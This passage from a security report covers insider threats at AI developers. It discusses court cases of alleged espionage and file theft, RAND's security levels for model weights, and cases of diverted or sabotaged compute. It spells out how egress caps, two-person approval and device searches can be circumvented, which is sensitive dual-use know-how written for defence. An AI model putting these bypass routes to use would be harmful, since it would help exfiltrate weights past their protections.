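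The trade-secret thefts are therefore proven, subject to that appeal. Whether anyone in China ever built anything from the documents is not.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team. Prosecutors accuse him of recording conversations he had no right to hear, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI itself reported the discovery of the device, but most of the rest of what follows is the prosecution's account.

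On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan, the Saudi national arrested in the case, was not authorized to enter the room or attend those meetings, but security cameras had filmed him nearby on several dates.

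The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes an October court filing in which prosecutors said Alfozan had altered the device so that it exchanged no data with the television. If so, the company's network monitoring had nothing to detect. Prosecutors also alleged in the filing that he had used his wife's AI chatbot account to learn how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt the card, and that his phone held photos of another hidden recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms.

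OpenAI said it used its own AI models to help identify him. It dismissed him on 9 October, the day federal agents arrested him. He was due to fly to Riyadh three days later with his wife and baby on one-way tickets. The company also said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. OpenAI made that statement early in the investigation and has the most to lose if it is wrong, but nothing in the later filings contradicts it.

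Prosecutors also cited WhatsApp messages in which an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to come home and join a new AI initiative. He allegedly agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. By itself this looks like ordinary recruitment, and the filing did not say that the royal had asked him to record anyone or take anything.

His wife's departure is also in dispute. She and the baby left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had paid for the original tickets and that a member of the Saudi military then booked new ones. The defence replied that this man was her brother-in-law, that she had left over a visa problem, and that she planned to return, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the accusations out of character and said he would investigate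 what had happened and who was responsible. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), he stressed that his client was charged over recording, not with stealing secrets or working for a foreign state.

In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI during September. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports their claims that he had put some of the recordings on Dropbox, made AI transcripts and sorted them by date, and had been in frequent contact with several people linked to the Saudi government. If the dates are right, the recording began weeks before anyone found the device behind the television, and that device can account for only the last few days of it.

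Prosecutors have been less consistent about what the recordings amount to. In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, they told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and had "certainly" found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The two statements are compatible, because an employee can have secret material on a computer without having stolen it in the legal sense. Prosecutors would still need to prove whom he meant to benefit. They also objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

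The magistrate, Alex Tse, had refused bail in October, noting that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay all of it. This time he released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to a New York Times report quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor, keep a curfew, stay in northern California and avoid contact with OpenAI's employees. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

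### Employees who move to a competitor

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI who helped train its chatbot, Grok. In *xAI v. Li*, filed in a California federal court in August 2025, the company alleged that he sold about $7 million of its shares that summer, accepted a job at OpenAI, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, and resigned a few days later. It said that he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying, and that it learned of the copying from its security logs after he left. According to the complaint, he then admitted, at a meeting his lawyer attended, that he had taken files.

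In early September, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order that required Li to hand over devices and account access and barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the status quo until a fuller hearing and does not decide whether the complaint is true.

xAI went on to sue OpenAI, which it accused of hiring its staff to obtain its secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the new employees used stolen secrets there. A company can thus have a strong case against the person who copied its files and a weak one against the competitor that hired him.

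The best-known dispute in the training-data business is between Scale AI and Mercor, which both supply AI developers with people who write, label and grade training examples. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale employee who had joined Mercor. Scale alleged that Ling had kept more than 100 confidential documents about its customers in a personal Google Drive, and had tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor before he left Scale. Ling said publicly that he had never used the files. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have Ling destroy the files.

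Even in this case, the documents were mainly about customers, and the complaint did not centre on the labelled data. But a labelling company's customer files can be sensitive for the customers too. For example, an order for ten thousand worked solutions in organic chemistry suggests what a developer wants its next model to do, and the developer cannot control which of the contractor's employees keeps a copy of the order.

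### What prosecution deters, and what it cannot undo

Ding's punishment went beyond a year in prison. His lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. They argued that the publicity was enough of a deterrent. Chhabria disagreed and said the need for deterrence made a sentence without prison hard to accept.

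The risk of losing a well-paid job and a family in California gives an engineer a strong reason not to steal. But it deters him only if he expects someone to notice, and Ding copied documents for nearly a year without interruption. It deters him even less if he plans to be abroad by the time the company finds out. Ding and Alfozan both had one-way tickets. The authorities reached both men before they left, but they reached Alfozan only three days before he was due to leave.

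Sentences also vary considerably. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian research company and pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. Gong's files concerned missile detection for the American military, which helps to explain the difference from Ding's sentence. Still, an AI engineer who compared the two cases might conclude that courts treat the theft of plans for a commercial AI cluster as much less serious, despite the national security statements that accompanied Ding's conviction.

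Courts have more power over a person who takes information than over the information itself. A court can seize laptops, order files deleted and bar an engineer from a particular job for a few months, but it cannot erase what he knows about how Google's chips communicate, and it has little control over a copy on a server in another country. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* observes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when those who benefit are overseas. The American government has started to use sanctions in such cases. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions can make it harder to do business with a company, but they cannot retrieve a document, and Ding's lawyers had already told the court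 that Zhisuan was defunct.

### Why documents and not weights

None of the four accounts centres on a model's weights. Only Ding's case has been proven, and he took documents. The material allegedly taken in the other cases consists of conversations, confidential files and customer plans. Such material may be easier to take than weights, or weights may also be taken without anyone finding out.

Much in the cases supports the first. Ding argued in his defence that many of Google's staff and contractors could open the documents. By contrast, only a small group at a developer can reach the weight files. Reading documents was part of Ding's job, so opening one more attracted no attention. His 14,000 pages were also far less data, since even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page they would come to 1.4 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth of a one-terabyte weight file. A recorder with a memory card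 doesn't use the network.

Demand probably also affects what insiders take. Someone changing jobs wants something that will make him useful to the new employer, and a training method or a customer list will do that without much explanation. A respectable competitor could hardly run another company's model without many of its own engineers knowing. The most likely buyers of stolen weights are states, criminal groups and companies beyond the reach of American courts, and most engineers have no dealings with any of them.

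The second explanation is based on how the thefts were discovered. Ding was caught because he advertised himself to investors. xAI says it searched Li's logs just after he left, and OpenAI's staff found a physical object. An engineer who copied weights for a foreign intelligence service and stayed in his job would give his employer none of these clues, since he would not be promoting a company or moving to a new job.

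But document theft is probably not easy to discover. Google didn't notice that Ding had taken 1,255 documents until he drew attention to himself, and it might still not have caught someone more discreet. Taking 25 PDFs a week, as he did, is also much less conspicuous than taking a terabyte of weights would be. Many document thefts have probably gone undiscovered, which makes the absence of weights from the court record less suspicious than it first appears.

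Four cases are too few to settle how often insider thefts involve weights. If one in five of the insider thefts that companies discover and take to court involved weights, four cases picked at random would still include none about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). That chance would fall below 5% only if the share were more than half. These figures also cover only the thefts that come to light. If companies were half as likely to discover a theft of weights as a theft of documents, one in five among the discovered cases would mean one in three among all of them.

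The explanation that insiders took what was easiest to take is better supported, because the cases show wide access and small files, while undiscovered theft of weights is conjecture. It is also more worrying for a developer that has locked up its weights and left everything else open. Ding was already trying to raise money for the chips and engineers he needed to use the documents he had taken.

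## How model weights could be copied, and the controls against it

A developer can guard its weights more closely than Google guarded the documents that Ding took, because the file is large, few employees need to read it, and the developer chooses which machines hold it. But the developer can't lock the file away, because chips have to read the weights whenever the model trains or answers a question. At each place where this happens, a different group of people could copy the weights.

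### Attackers and security levels

By 2024, several AI developers had promised stronger security for more dangerous models without specifying the measures. A RAND study tried to specify them, and much later work builds on it. The study covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not sabotage or the misuse of a model through its ordinary interface.

The study sorts its 38 methods of attack into nine categories. Four are kinds of ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, defeating the access-control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as training an imitation on the model's answers), eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence (working through people). The study included a method if there was evidence of its use, if most of the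 experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them reported unpublished cases.

Human intelligence covers bribery or persuasion, extortion, getting a trained candidate hired, gaining leverage over the company (as an investor, for example), and obtaining access with its leaders' consent. RAND thinks most people underestimate how easy recruitment is, because the recruiter does not have to say whom he works for. For example, a spy could approach an engineer who believes AI is moving too fast, tell her that a campaign group wants proof of careless security, and ask for one harmless file. Once she has sent it, he can threaten to report her unless she sends more.

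RAND then divided attackers into five numbered classes by the people, time and money they have. Its experts judged how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Each class has a security level with the same number, which describes what it would take to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
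| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

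RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, so a developer that announces SL2 is not claiming protection against its own staff. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap, so a developer could stop the syndicates and still be vulnerable to its own engineers. An engineer recruited by a capable intelligence service is even harder to stop, because she has the state's money and skills as well as her own access.

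The levels are based on judgement, and no one has checked them against a count of thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND calls for two layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, partly because any one defence may fail. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

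Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in 2026 from weights to know-how. They kept the levels for weights and added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, so a developer might protect its weights at the fourth level and its training methods only at the second. They list 44 methods of attack, six of them new, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Keeping weights on servers and off laptops removes whole groups of attacks, but no such rule would work for ideas. The main defence for ideas is to divide them into compartments, so that a spy hired by the company reaches only one. At the top level nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, a severe restriction in a field where researchers constantly combine ideas. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

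SL5 is still being designed. In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach it, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, formed since then, is trying to have workable designs ready before developers need them. Some measures involve rethinking how data centres are built, and could take years.

### From checkpoint to serving machine

During training, the cluster saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The engineers who run the training job, the cluster's administrators and, if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's technicians may be able to reach these copies. To protect stored weights, RAND proposes encrypting them, keeping the keys in a separate management system, limiting storage to a small number of central locations, and using machines that aren't also used for less sensitive work. These controls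 don't cover the training code, which has to read and change every weight. Someone who can alter that code could copy the weights without opening a checkpoint file, so the developer has to control changes to the code as strictly as access to the checkpoints.

After training, researchers fine-tune the model, test it and study how it works internally, which is called interpretability research. Popular debugging and interpretability software often gives its users the complete weights. More people have a good reason to want broad access at this stage than at any other.

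The developer then copies the finished model to the data centres that will run it. At SL3, RAND would let only 20 people make such copies. Each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior figure such as the head of information security.

The engineers who keep the service running and the technicians in the data centre have much more direct access to the machines holding the weights than customers or most staff do. Encrypting the weights on disk no longer protects them once a machine has decrypted them into memory, which it normally has to do before it can answer requests. The internal service for staff needs at least as much protection as the one for customers, since it may run a newer model or one without safety filters. RAND warns against leaving any separate, unmonitored route to a highly capable model.

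When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the customer's employees become insiders in practice, but the developer can't see their managers or logs. The SL3 measures bar outside services from accessing the weights, which seems to rule this arrangement out unless the hardware prevents the customer from accessing them.

Copies of the weights can also remain after they are no longer needed. Backups, old checkpoints and forgotten test servers may be less well protected than the production model, and RAND lists targeting less secure copies as a separate method of attack. At SL2, researchers may make untracked copies if the developer either protects every copy to the same standard or regularly searches for copies that fall short of it. At SL3, researchers cannot make untracked copies.

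### Fewer people, and narrower access

RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output, and at most 50 should be able to work with the weights freely on an isolated network. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, the illustrative figure used earlier, the yearly chance that at least one is willing is about 10% among 100 people and 2% among the 20 who can make copies. Permissions should also lapse unless renewed, because otherwise the list of people with access grows with every project.

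Shortening the list of people with access to the weights does not address the risk from those who stay on it, who are likely to be the most skilled and may include the administrators who maintain the list. How many people should have access was also one of the most disputed points in the interviews. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND avoids the dispute by proposing that researchers get narrower access, through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

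The strictest interface offers only functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out. For fine-tuning, a researcher can pass examples through the model and send corrections back without seeing the weights that change. Checking is difficult because a function that looks harmless can still leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight, someone could call it a trillion times to copy the model. Letting researchers score the model's output by any rule they like is similarly risky, because they could use the scores to extract the weights.

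A looser interface lets researchers run any code they like beside the weights but caps how much data comes out. The loosest is a room full of computers with no outside connection and every port disabled, where guards stop anyone from carrying electronics in or out. People inside can use the weights however they like. This suits the most open-ended research, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. It also depends on guards finding every device at the door, which RAND expects may become harder.

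### A second person's approval

Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve access to weights is an example of two-party authorisation. Under RAND's SL3, at least two people must also approve any update to the sensitive code around the weights. This stops a lone engineer, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, from quietly weakening the interface's controls.

A rule that a second person must approve code changes can be bypassed by an engineer who can use the emergency override found in many code management systems, or by anyone who can edit the file directly on the server. Both routes have to be closed for the rule to work. An outsider who controls two employees' laptops can also propose a change from one and approve it from the other a minute later. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other people can see the change and block it.

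A delay is less useful against a change that looks innocent. A reviewer with thirty requests to get through may approve code he hasn't understood, particularly from a colleague whose work is usually good. The review rule is also much weaker if the first insider can recruit the second, as the earlier collusion calculation showed, and it doesn't bind an executive who can suspend it.

SL4 extends the principle to physical access. Neither one person nor two people together should be able to reach the protected machines without further approval. This is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule, and would have helped in a case like the Northern Bank's, where thieves needed only two managers.

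### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the data before calculating with it. An administrator with enough control over the machine can then read the data from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

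In RAND's proposed design for securing model weights, the protected area generates an encryption key and never releases it. The weights arrive encrypted with that key. Only code that the developer has audited and signed can run inside the protected area, where it decrypts the weights and sends out only the computed answer. A cloud administrator who copied the file would have an encrypted version and no key.

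That makes it the most direct answer to Habryka's worry about staff at the companies that host a developer's models. It would also let a customer run a model on its own premises without the developer handing over the weights. But the employees who approve and sign the code gain a lot of power, because the protected area will run any code with a valid signature, including a malicious version that a dishonest engineer gets signed. Mistakes in approved code could also leak weights. And the protection covers only the machines that use it, so an ordinary checkpoint left over from training is as exposed as before.

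In mid-2024, the confidential computing available for AI chips also did not protect against physical tampering with the hardware, and RAND considered the technology too immature for production use. Its experts nevertheless agreed overwhelmingly that it should be the next step. Two years later, in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, specialists placed confidential computing fourth in importance among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

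A hardware module for AI would run and fine-tune a model but have no means of outputting its weights. RAND proposes it for SL5 and compares it to the devices that guard the master keys behind secure websites. Those keys are tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, and the AI module would also have to do an enormous amount of calculation.

### Egress limits and logs

Limits on egress, the data leaving the machines that hold the weights, make a large model slow to steal. Stored at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes per second, copying it out would take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. If the developer allows only one gigabyte out per day, the same transfer takes 1,000 days. By then the model would be well behind its successors, and the security team would have had almost three years to notice the transfer. Anthropic announced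 preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025.

A thief could finish sooner by taking a compressed version of the model. Models that store each weight in four bits, half a byte, still perform decently, and copying one at a gigabyte a day would take 500 days. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which work on any given question, and RAND thinks that as little as a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit version is 125 gigabytes, which would take about four months to copy. Developers should therefore set their limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

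RAND itself suggests a much tighter limit for researchers who run their own code: one gigabyte a month each. At that rate, a single thief would need more than ten years to take those 125 gigabytes. But perhaps 50 people would have this quota, and five of them working together would need about two years. RAND's example figures are also slightly inconsistent for a model of this size. They include a limit on total output of 1% of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes here. One researcher using her full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, and all 50 would take out 600.

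Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem, because a model that serves the public has to send out answers all day. For SL4, RAND proposes capping all data that leaves a protected installation at about 5% of the size of the weights per year, and enforcing the cap with hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth. For a one-terabyte model, that is 137 megabytes a day. If a token takes four bytes of text, the installation could send out about 34 million tokens a day, or 400 a second. A popular service needs far more, so the developer would have to split its machines into many small installations, each with its own cap. An insider with access to several installations could then take data up to the cap from each. Raising the cap instead would let a thief take more data from a single installation.

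This may be why the experts interviewed had what RAND calls a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they hardly affect honest users. Others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different machines. A research cluster can operate under a low cap because it sends out little data, but a public service can't.

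A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. At SL4, RAND would therefore keep phones, laptops and memory sticks away from the protected machines, and have staff remove or block the machines' spare ports. At SL5, any data that has to be carried out of an isolated network would go on encrypted media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends only regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly. Prosecutors say the recorder at OpenAI had been behind the television for about two days, so a monthly search could easily have missed it.

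Rate limits on outgoing data are less effective at protecting smaller models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so a thief could copy all of it in five weeks at a gigabyte a day. RAND acknowledges that rate limits may stop being practical if models of that size become dangerous.

Logs make a slow theft risky if someone reads them. From SL2 on, the developer records every sensitive action in a log that can be added to but not edited, and by SL4 the hardware prevents changes. Automated checks flag unusual volumes, long connections or output that isn't readable text. RAND also describes decoys, such as a fake weight file on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to open, although many experts doubt that these work. An alert in the first week can save most of the file if a low egress cap has slowed the copying, but without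 a cap the whole file may be gone before the alert arrives. xAI said it learned from its logs what Li had copied, but only after he had left.

### The leaks on record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights, which developers keep to themselves. None of the cases that reached the courts in 2026 adds one. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security specialists who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

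Both leaks that RAND had counted by early 2024 involved models that the developer had already given to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The leaker didn't have to break into Meta, because many people whom Meta hardly knew and could not supervise already had copies.

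Mistral, a French developer, had shared one of its models with a smaller group of early customers. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it. This was an insider leak in a stricter sense, because the leaker worked for a company that had a commercial agreement with Mistral. The leaked copy had been compressed, and this kind of compression weakens egress limits. It also carried a watermark, which can help identify the source of a leaked copy but doesn't let the developer recover it.

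Stronger security on the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak, because the developers had given access to people they did not employ and relied on those people's agreement not to pass the weights on. The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a developer can protect a model it has never shared.

### What developers promise about insiders

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to set its security goals. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Taken literally, the SL2 goal does not cover insiders. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead listed practices for models it rates as High in capability, including layered defences, access limited to what each job requires,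 monitoring and outside audits. Outsiders can see from this list what the company intends to do, but not which of its own staff it expects to stop.

Anthropic's policy was more specific, and so attracted more argument. At the time, it set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 standard covers threats from criminal groups, corporate spies and internal employees, among others. Before 14 May 2025, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, according to its list of changes, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

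The standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a term that included anyone who could even request access, so it covered only the staff who would find it hardest to steal the weights. This is much weaker than SL3, whose interface and approval measures are aimed largely at authorised users. Because of the timing, critics suspected that Anthropic could not meet its earlier wording. The Anthropic employee who later debated Habryka defended the narrower aim, arguing that at that level of capability the main danger came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so it was enough to screen out most opportunistic attackers. He agreed that the next version should be clearer.

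Habryka's own concern was the companies that host the weights. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would, within a year, consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights. To show how a theft might be profitable, he supposed that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing the weights made this 10% more likely. If that means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the theft would be profitable on average only if the scandal cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. One critic replied that executives would face prison, which this calculation leaves out. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers had cheated on emissions tests despite enormous penalties. His 6% is a guess, and neither he nor the critic produced evidence that a cloud company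 had considered such a theft.

Anthropic changed the promise they were arguing about in February 2026. Its original policy required stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model passed a capability threshold. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also promised to pause development if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports and external review, and moves the notes on ASLs to an appendix. The public parts of a risk report may be redacted, so what outsiders can learn about insider controls depends heavily on the external reviewers. With enough access, the reviewers could count the people who can reach the weights, at Anthropic and at its hosts, and test the controls themselves.

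## How staff divert computing power, and how it is noticed

An employee who diverts compute runs the job on the employer's own chips, so at most the result has to leave, whereas someone who steals weights has to get a very large file past the egress limits. More people are also in a position to divert compute, since far more staff can submit jobs than can read the weight files.

### How a shared cluster divides its work

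A developer's leaders divide the compute among projects, such as training the next model, safety research and serving customers. Each project gets a quota, which may limit how many chips it can hold at once or how many chip-hours it can use in the quarter. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Projects also have priorities, so an urgent training run can start ahead of a routine experiment or push it off the machines.

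Software called a scheduler applies these rules. Academic supercomputers often use one called Slurm, and many technology companies use Kubernetes. To run an experiment, a researcher submits a job that specifies her account, the project to charge, the number of chips, a time limit and the program to run. The scheduler confirms that she belongs to the project and that the project has quota left, then queues the job until enough chips are free. When the job ends, the scheduler records who used which machines and for how long. The finance team, or the cloud company that owns the chips, turns those records into bills.

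Some chips sit idle even on a busy cluster, for instance while a large job waits for its last few machines. Many operators run low-priority jobs on these chips, which the scheduler stops when a higher-priority job needs the capacity. Because using spare capacity is normal, improper use of it is harder to recognise.

This process doesn't check whether the work serves the project. The scheduler can confirm that a job charged to "evaluation" has evaluation hours left, but not that the job is an evaluation, because the researcher wrote both the label and the program. Someone could read every program before it runs, but then a research group that submits thousands of short jobs a week would get very little done.

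### Forms of diversion

The simplest method is to run unapproved work under a real project, as the researcher in the earlier example did when he trained a share-trading model as "evaluation runs". This takes almost no forgery, because the account, project and quota are all genuine. The boundary between acceptable use and diversion is also unclear. If a researcher finishes a study with 5,000 chip-hours to spare and tries out an idea of his own, many managers would be pleased. If he keeps the results for a company he plans to found, he has diverted compute, although the job might look identical.

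Staff can also use the credentials of a colleague, a former employee or a team's shared account for automated jobs. The log then shows the wrong person's name, or no individual's name, so an investigator who finds an employee's name there has to consider that someone else may have used the account. Outsiders also use other people's credentials. Cybernews' *Canadian hackers accused of hijacking university computers to mine cryptocurrency* describes American charges that two men stole login details at universities with supercomputers between 2016 and 2019. One of them first appeared before a judge in November 2026. The charges are unproven, and neither man is accused of being an insider.

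Staff who control the machines could resell capacity. For example, an administrator might mark forty servers as broken and rent them to an outside customer while colleagues think the servers are waiting for repair. An employee could also sell answers from an internal model instead of time on the chips. Resale requires a connection to the buyer and a payment, so it leaves more traces than a private experiment.

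Employees can also divert compute without using it themselves, by altering a colleague's code so that a training run fails or learns nothing useful. The company still pays for the usual hours of chip time but gets no benefit from them.

### Mining on borrowed machines

Several of the best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining. Miners use computers to search for numbers that pass a mathematical test, and the currency's network rewards them with new coins. The main costs are hardware and electricity. When an employee mines on an employer's computer, the employer pays for both, so almost all the revenue is profit for the employee.

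Engineers at Russia's Federal Nuclear Center in the closed city of Sarov tried to mine bitcoin on one of the country's most powerful supercomputers. The machine normally stayed offline for security. The authorities caught the engineers after they connected it to the internet, and the Federal Security Service took over the case, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018). The court convicted three people. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) reports that Denis Baykov was fined 450,000 roubles, about $7,000. The newspaper's *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) later reported that Andrei Shatokhin received a four-year suspended sentence and Andrei Rybkin was sentenced to three years and three months in a penal colony.

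The group had worked mostly at night on unused computers, from May to September 2017, and caused only $17,700 in damage, according to court materials. The court convicted Rybkin of illegally accessing computer information, breaking the rules for operating the machine and spreading a virus. Putting a nuclear laboratory's computer online was presumably much more serious than the lost computing time, which would explain why his sentence looks severe for the amount of damage.

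An American researcher used far more compute and received a milder penalty. He mined bitcoin on two universities' supercomputers, which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, had funded. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) found that he had misused over $150,000 of computer time to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised any. He had connected remotely, in one case through a mirror site in Europe, and both universities thought he might have been trying to hide his activity. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and the NSF suspended him across the federal government.

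The researcher thus used between $15 and $19 of computing for each dollar of bitcoin. A miner who paid for the computing would have lost money, but he wasn't paying for it. By the time the government auctioned the coins, their price had risen so much that the foundation got back almost $820,000, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

At Harvard, also in 2014, someone used a research cluster called Odyssey to mine dogecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an email to users from James Cuff, the dean in charge of research computing, saying that the operation was "consuming significant resources" to take part in a mining contest. The person permanently lost access to all of the university's research computing. A postdoctoral fellow who invested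 in dogecoin guessed that several days of mining could have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

These cases are a poor guide to how easily an AI developer would notice diversion. Cryptocurrency mining requires contact with an outside network and looks very different from computing jobs in nuclear physics or biology, whereas a private training run on a developer's cluster would look much like the other jobs there.

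### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging model training. Heise's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"* reports that he belonged to an advertising technology team and that the interference affected another team's work in the same department. Mo and Goh (2024) of Reuters cite a Chinese legal newspaper's account of an internal memo that alleged code manipulation and unauthorised modifications.

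Social media posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost as much as $10 million. Fortune (2024) reports that ByteDance called rumours about the number of chips and the losses "seriously exaggerated". The company also said that the sabotage had affected only a research project, not its commercial projects, online business or large models.

The company had an interest in playing down the damage, but when it sued the former intern in a Beijing court, it had reason to claim as much as it could support. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). This suggests a loss well below the rumoured $10 million, but it doesn't establish how many chips were involved. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, $1.1 million would pay for about 370,000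 chip-hours, or roughly 8,000 chips for two days or 500 chips for a month. Part of the claim may have been for staff time.

Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. Other posts alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. Both accounts are second-hand and the posts are unverified, but they are plausible. Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so engineers would normally look for a bug before suspecting a colleague.

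An audit of chip-hours would not have helped, because the affected jobs were approved. Recording who changes the code and requiring someone else to approve each change are more useful against this kind of sabotage.

### What one per cent of a cluster could train

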